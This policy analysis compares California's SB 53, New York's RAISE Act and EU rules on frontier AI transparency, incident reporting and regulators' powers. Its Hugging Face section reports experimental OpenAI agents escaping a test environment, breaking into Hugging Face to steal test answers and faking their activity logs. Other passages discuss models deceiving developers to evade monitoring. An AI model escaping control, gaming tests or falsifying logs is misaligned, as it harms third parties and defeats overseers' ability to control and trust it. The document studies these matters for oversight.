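
Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law sets no start date for the five years.

The only retention period in SB 53 is five years, and it applies only to information that a company redacts from its published documents. For example, if a company's report includes a score of 53% on a virology test and the company blacks out the number, it must keep the number for five years. If it had left the score out of the report, it could delete the score the next day.

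### Confidential reports to the state

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Models that a company uses only internally can still be dangerous, for instance if they write much of its code or help to train their successors. The developer must send the summaries every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The statute doesn't say how often these assessments must be made, so a developer that makes few will have little to summarise.

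All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
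- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would have no duty to tell California if the theft had not yet hurt anyone, whereas the European Code of Practice gives it five days to report a serious breach of this kind.

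The incident form is short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not require the root cause analysis that the European Code does. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about incidents. Because the law covers so few companies, the Office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

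### False statements, penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages those risks. The law also bans large developers from making such claims about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defence if it acted in good faith and its claim was reasonable in the circumstances.

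To use that defence, a company must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. An honest executive who never looked at the test results could fail the second requirement. The defence gives careful companies a reason to keep their test records, which would help to show that a mistaken claim was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't stop a dishonest company from deleting the evidence against it. A start-up can avoid the ban by publishing Lantern AI's seven lines, which make no claim about catastrophic risk.

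The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers face it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion, which the European Commission could fine up to $600 million. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so repeated false statements might lead to several million dollars in penalties. A company publicly sued for lying about safety could well lose more money from departing customers than from penalties.

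California also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

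The new whistleblower protection may do more to expose false records than the filing rules do. A laboratory employee who noticed altered test cards exposed the fraud over the Navy's steel, after the certificates had been accepted for decades. But the protection does not cover every employee. An accountant who found that the company had understated its training computation, for example, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

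### What New York copied and what it added

New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), matches California's law on the ten framework topics, the seven basic report items and the four extra summaries for large developers. It also has the same redaction rule, including the five-year period, the same definition of a critical safety incident and the same good-faith exception.

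California and New York word the framework duty slightly differently. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that wrote one vague framework for both states would be in a weaker position in New York.

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. That period can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from when the developer "discovered" the incident. Suppose a company has strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 10 March. New York could expect a report by 4 March. California's deadline would be 16 March if discovery means first having the evidence, or 25 March if it means confirming the incident.

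In New York, a developer needs the agreement of DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California the developer can set a different schedule itself. DIGIT may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From January 2028, it will publish a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to the act.

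A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, except that DIGIT does not have to approve the company or its models. The statement contains names, addresses, three contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many have none. The penalty for filing late or leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day.

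New York's act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a developer fails to provide a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework. The act has no whistleblower chapter like California's.

DIGIT's power to write rules could eventually matter more than any of these differences. The act gives examples of requirements DIGIT could add, including information after an incident and direct delivery of frameworks. The list is not exhaustive, so DIGIT could arguably also require companies to keep test records, which New York's legislature had already voted to require once.

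### What lawmakers removed

An earlier version of SB 53, kept in the California Legislature's record of amendments, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported on whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and sent a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days. The protocol would also have had to describe testing procedures "in specific detail". The version that passed dropped the audit and required companies only to describe their approach.

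Lawmakers made these and other cuts "to address opposition concerns", according to a California Assembly committee's *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computation threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Lawmakers also seem to have dropped a plan to publish internal-use assessments. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists their "publication" in its outline of the August text, but the final law keeps summaries of the assessments confidential.

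Under the dropped audit requirement, an auditor could have established whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether they were the right tests. No company would have needed an audit before 2030.

New York dropped a requirement to keep detailed test records that its legislature had passed in June 2025. In that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. A company that offered a model from March 2027 to March 2029 would have had to keep its test records until March 2034.

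In the earlier virology example, the company would have had to keep enough detail about the questions, the instructions to the model and the grading for someone else to rerun the test. If the new score was 70% instead of 53%, the company would have had to explain the difference.

The duty had weaknesses. Developers had to record this information only "as and when reasonably possible". The Attorney General could demand to see the safety protocol, but the bill gave no such right to the test records and did not clearly require companies to keep every transcript. The version that passed also dropped an audit duty and the wording in an earlier New York State Senate print that required protocols specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them.

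The amendment repealed the entire 2025 text and replaced it with the near copy of SB 53, which has no duty to keep test records. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act took effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so its duty to keep records of repeatable tests was formally in force for only eight days before the amendment removed it and postponed the act. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry and that the sponsors wanted stronger safeguards.

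| Subject | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | Detailed enough to repeat the tests; kept during deployment plus five years | No duty | No duty |
| Unredacted text | Whole safety protocol; same period | Redacted information; five years | Redacted information; five years |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
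| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft shows a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable after death or injury | Reportable after death or injury |
| First incident report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Responsible staff | Company names senior people | Company names contacts | No named person |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

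The amended act is stricter about false statements because it can also apply to those made carelessly. The June version banned them only if a developer made them "knowingly", so the Attorney General would have had to prove what the company knew. But the June version also expressly covered misleading omissions, which are the more likely problem in a report that can be a few lines long.

### Models below the computation threshold

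Both laws attach nearly all their duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also highlights the figure.

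A company whose models all fall below the threshold is not a frontier developer and owes the states nothing under these laws, however capable its models are. "Most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one model above it, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer. Its smaller models would still escape most of the duties. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations by a large frontier developer, the definitions work out like this:

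| Duty | Does it cover the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No | It has to apply only to frontier models |
| Transparency report | No | It is due only for frontier models |
| Internal-use summaries | No | They concern internal use of frontier models |
| Incident reports | No | California encourages them for other models but does not require them |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | The definition of that risk involves a frontier model |
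| Ban on false statements about following the framework | Arguably | The clause does not mention frontier models |
| Whistleblower protection in California | Yes | It covers dangers from any foundation model |

The clause on following the framework could matter if a large developer publishes a system card for the smaller model and falsely claims to have tested it under its framework. The Attorney General could argue that this is a false statement about compliance. The company could reply that, as a legal document, the framework covers only frontier models, so statements about other models fall outside the law. No court has settled this question, which would not arise if the company published no system card.

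The same model's training compute is five times the European threshold of 10^25 operations. If its maker has signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office will normally receive a full Model Report on it, even though neither state requires the maker to publish anything about it.

California lawmakers wrote in their findings that models "behind the frontier" might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. They did not mention models at the frontier that use little computation. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If that number halved every year, a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 4 × 10^25 in 2027. It would be just as capable but would no longer be a frontier model in law.

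The count includes later training. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, below the threshold of 10^26. Another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and the developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released the updated model.

In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The statutes do not say whether the large model's training counts towards the small one's total. A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it inside the company, and release a distilled version that took 5 × 10^25. The company's framework and confidential summaries would have to cover the large model, but the company would not have to publish a report on it because it was never deployed. New York's June 2025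 text covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computation cost more than $5 million, but the amendment removed that rule.

Even knowledgeable outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion that backslashN (2026) began on the LessWrong forum, the commenter Vladimir Nesov tried to work out which Claude models were below the threshold. He put several versions of Claude Opus below it and Mythos and Fable above it. He had previously guessed that one generation of Opus started with 3 × 10^26 operations, which probably put a model on the wrong side of the legal threshold. Another participant noted that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as the legal definition does, but that this clarification came in a social media post.

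California's first yearly review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review must also consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply. The Department can only advise the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, so changing it will take another statute.

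It will also require a better measure, and none is obvious. Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss is more closely related to ability than the number of operations is, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of how to write code and solve scientific problems. A loss threshold would also depend on the company's own measurement.

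### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Congress could override both laws, as SB 53 acknowledges. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

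An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. IAPP reports that she presented it as a joint benchmark with California while the federal government "lags behind".

Both states were still building on their laws in November 2026. New York's Attorney General announced her enforcement unit, and California's Governor promised next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A company would be taking a real risk if it ignored its state duties in the hope that the federal government would remove them.

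Each state may also designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own, which developers can then follow instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Neither statute allows this for safety frameworks or transparency reports. If Congress pre-empted those requirements without a substitute, Americans would lose the only safety reports on frontier models that these laws guarantee them, while the AI Office in Brussels would still receive its confidential ones.

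### The state reports and the five questions

A transparency report is at least specific enough to cover a particular model with a release date. But the law doesn't require a version number or a hash, and it lets the developer judge which later changes are substantial. So a reader in June may be using a noticeably different model from the one the company described in March.

Outsiders can check whether a company set its threshold before testing a model more easily in California and New York than in Europe, because anyone can save a copy of a published framework and compare it with the next one. But a company has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. It could raise a threshold on 1 October, release a model on 2 October, and publish the new threshold with its justification on 31 October. Until then, readers would be judging the model by the old threshold.

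The two states' laws are weakest on keeping the underlying records. A developer may delete its transcripts, grades and even scores without breaking either law, unless it has committed to keeping them in its own framework.

Independent checking depends mainly on what a company volunteers. The company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it need not use any. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government the power to verify their claims. The statute covers disclosure in much more detail than verification, and no clause lets the Office of Emergency Services ask for the tests behind a summary.

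Large developers are liable for false or missing documents, though the penalties are small for companies of their size. No individual has to sign a report. New York's June 2025 text would have required companies to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Under the final version, the people they name only have to answer the state's enquiries.

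## What do companies' published safety reports let a reader check?

Since most of the EU's records are confidential, customers, researchers and journalists have to judge a model from what the company publishes, mainly its safety framework and system cards. Readers can often use these documents to check whether the company has followed its own rules. It is much harder to check whether its test results are right, or whether it drew the right conclusion from them.

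### How much companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers have graded AI companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts the average score at 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

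Part of this fall may come from changes in the scoring. The researchers updated the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter, so a company could have published the same information in both years and still lost points. They also added four new companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The scores came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law made companies more open.

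*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that for the index's first edition, the researchers collected public information themselves and let companies dispute their scores. For the second edition, 14 companies prepared reports for the researchers. Both methods help catch the graders' mistakes, but a high score doesn't show that a company's disclosures are true, and neither does a high grade for a training-data summary.

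Safety information is often missing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the public descriptions that accompany many models. More than 90% covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers of models anyone can download often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested it, what failures they saw, or what kind of attack defeats its safeguards. How much they wrote about safety depended more on the company than on the model's popularity.

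Long reports can also leave out test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Google's brief account of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with the 150 pages Anthropic published on its own model. Both companies sometimes described a test but withheld the result.

Even a published result may be impossible to reproduce. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sorts safety claims into five types and lists what an outsider would need to evaluate each. For one type, the list includes the training settings, an early copy of the model, the evaluation software, and the reward model that scored the model's answers during training, but developers almost never release the last two.

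### How safety frameworks change

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each score, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see the basis for it. But companies revise their frameworks, and the scores apply only to the versions the researchers read.

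In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments from one public version of the same twelve developers' frameworks to the next. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the scope of a promise, or how strongly the company bound itself. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change.

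Zhu found 392 material changes in eight revisions that came with a company's account of what had changed. Companies clearly announced 140 of them. For another 134, they mentioned the general kind of commitment but not what had happened to it, and they did not mention the remaining 118 at all. Readers therefore could not clearly identify 64% of the changes from the companies' accounts.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
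|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Zhu also traced four revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them. Across all twelve revisions, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

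A reader could miss that one of Google DeepMind's changes made a threshold less specific. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but the new version refers only to "historical rates". If a model doubled the pace of research, a reader could have told that it met the old threshold, but might not be able to tell whether it meets the new one.

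These figures have some weaknesses. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, and he did most of the first pass with Claude, which is made by one of the companies he was grading. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 commitments and rated 52% and 55% of the changes as not clearly announced, compared with Zhu's 58%, but they often disagreed with him about whether an announcement was complete or partial. The counts also give a small loosening the same weight as the removal of a major safeguard. Still, the overall pattern fits a warning from the Future of Life Institute. KQED reports that the institute, which reviewed nine AI companies, thinks many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments.

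A company could fix most of this with little effort by publishing a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. A reader with only the company's two written summaries would have missed two of them. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed.

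### One claim about chemical and biological weapons

A company's conclusion about a dangerous ability depends on a threshold, tests, and someone's judgement of the results. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, this means the model can meaningfully help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concludes that the model does not reach the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new types of weapon.

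Readers can see both definitions, but "meaningful help" isn't defined numerically, so two experts could agree on everything the model did in a test and still disagree about whether it reached the threshold. Anthropic also sets these thresholds itself.

The tests behind such conclusions have become less decisive. *Section 2*, which summarises Anthropic's evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the model reached the top of the scale on many tests. If one model scores 98 out of 100 and its successor scores 99, the test can't show how much more dangerous the successor is. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its framework, which puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk.

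Something similar happened with the threshold for autonomous work. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task, where the threshold was 100-fold. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached the next level of autonomy, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions. Even if all 16 had agreed and were a random sample of staff, up to about 17% of staff could have held the opposite view (at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Anthropic's staff know the model well, so their opinion has some value as evidence, but outsiders can't examine it as they could a transcript.

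Most readers also cannot repeat the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A researcher who put the test questions to Fable would largely be measuring those safeguards, not what the underlying model knows. Giving everyone access to Mythos would make the results easier to check, but would also give dangerous help to anyone who wanted it. Readers therefore have to rely to some extent on the company or a trusted outsider for information about these capabilities.

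Anthropic tells readers when it is unsure. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it calls its view that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Readers would learn more from a probability, since "much less clear" could mean the company is 90% confident or only 60%.

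Anthropic bases its rating of the risk from Opus 5's own behaviour partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk. It says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and has no new worrying traits. This saves repeated work, but a reader who wants to check the reasoning also has to read the Fable 5 card, and a mistake there could affect both ratings.

The final step is deciding which safeguards to apply. According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection against misuse, called ASL-3, that it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. Users can see some of that protection when the model refuses a request. Anthropic has little reason to claim falsely that the model reaches CB-1, since that finding commits it to extra safeguards. Its conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2 deserves less trust because it lets the company avoid stricter safeguards.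 The CB-2 judgement also matters more to public safety, and readers depend most on the company's word for it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

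OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

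OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, according to OpenAI's tests and internal experts. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes.

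Ambiguous wording in a safety framework can prevent outsiders from checking whether the company followed it. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the High rating alone made the safeguards mandatory, and anyone could spot the breach by comparing the framework with the system card. If OpenAI's reading is right, whether there was a breach depends on how autonomous the model was, and readers have to rely on the company's substitute tests and its staff's opinion.

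Some evidence favours the Midas Project's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. That analysis predates the dispute, so its writer had no stake in it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. But OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model, before anyone had accused it, which would help a defence of good faith. Its position would have been much stronger if it had corrected the framework first.

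The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the state does not appear to have announced any finding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the case "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Johnston thinks following the plan shouldn't be hard, because a company chooses its own plan and may change it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

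In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them.

SB 53 did not require a transparency report on these experimental models, because OpenAI had not released them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on what companies should publish about models they use internally. It proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, except for details that would be risky to publish.

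California's incident rules did not help either. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. LawAI, which analyses AI law, thinks this is less clear. If no one has been harmed, only certain kinds of deception by a model must be reported, and an attack that began during a test may not qualify. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

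The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and is rewriting its safety rules because of it. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has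 also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from its investigators. CyberScoop asked the company for comment, but its article *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) does not report a reply. The state still has to prove these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business.

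### What public promises achieve

These cases support part of the argument for making companies publish safety reports. Once a claim is public, critics can compare it with what the company does later. The Midas Project challenged OpenAI using only two published documents. Public records can also make companies more careful about details. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also changed its description of an earlier promise from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match what it had originally written. Anyone could check that change in wording because the earlier card was public.

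Readers can check what changed in a framework only if the old text remains available. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a framework file but kept the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. Anthropic also withdrew three old versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the texts. For now, the public record depends partly on volunteers and archives that save copies before the originals disappear.

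Published reports also do not reliably show when a company's assurances conflict with what happened. OpenAI's assurances about its test environments came into doubt because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI then disclosed its role. If the damage the agents caused had been less obvious, the assurances might still look sound. Mission Local also reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so even a company that keeps every log may need a separate copy that its models cannot change.

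Companies can be liable for their public statements under other laws as well as the new AI laws. California is using OpenAI's public assurances against the company under the state's unfair competition law. Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, including a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

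Lawsuits like this one could discourage honesty. Most of the quotations are warnings that the public benefits from hearing, and a cautious lawyer might now advise executives to stop giving them. Lawyers also have a reason to weaken frameworks now that the promises in them are enforceable, but Zhu's figures don't show this happening so far. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to commitments in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 72% afterwards. The share of changes that companies did not clearly announce rose from 60% to 67%, so there is no sign that the law made them more open about their revisions either. There were only twelve revisions in total, so neither difference is strong evidence of a change.

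The more precisely a company writes a public report, the more readers gain from it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High", which gave its critics a specific claim to compare with a specific rule. If the company had written only that the model raised "increased cybersecurity concerns", it would have been just as truthful, but the Midas Project would have had little basis for a complaint.

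## How can regulators check the records, and what have they asked for?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand answers from a company about its system card, test the model and fine the company for misleading it. Other readers can ask for more detail, but the company does not have to answer them. By early December, the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had announced no fine.

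### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs, as the Future of Life Institute explains. The power to request other information may matter more, because it covers invoices and training logs that could show that a token count in the technical file is false. If the provider had deleted its logs, the Commission would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

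Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information the Commission has received is insufficient to judge this. The Commission can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks. Before August, it could get access only if companies agreed. When Anthropic turned down a meeting with EU politicians and officials about its Mythos model, reportedly because of short notice, a Commission spokesperson promised to obtain access later "if needed", according to IAPP.

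*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the European Commission can test models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, with at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. Officials could therefore test a version without safeguards. They can also make the provider switch off logging of their activity, since the provider could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model on them.

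**Required measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. To order measures against a risk, it first needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission usually talks to the provider before it orders anything, and can make the provider's promises binding.

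In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This partly makes up for letting companies release a model before the AI Office has read the Model Report.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it.

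The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. It can also fine a provider for failing to answer an Article 91 request, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model is harmless.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Documents sent under the regulation need a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The regulation does not make the signer personally liable if the contents are false. The technical file and the Model Report do not require a signature.

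The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If a provider gave a false answer on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sent another request for information about it in September 2031, the Commission would have until September 2036 to fine the provider. Under the Code, the provider could delete its records of an October 2026 incident in October 2031, so some of the evidence could be gone before a slow investigation ends.

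### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that they were more complicated than the title implies. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the safety questions to Euractiv. They covered three subjects:

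- how companies protect their models, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

She did not say which companies received them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

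The safety questions cover working practices that test scores can't show. Companies will still be describing their own practices, but they now take a legal risk if they exaggerate. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it if it still doesn't answer.

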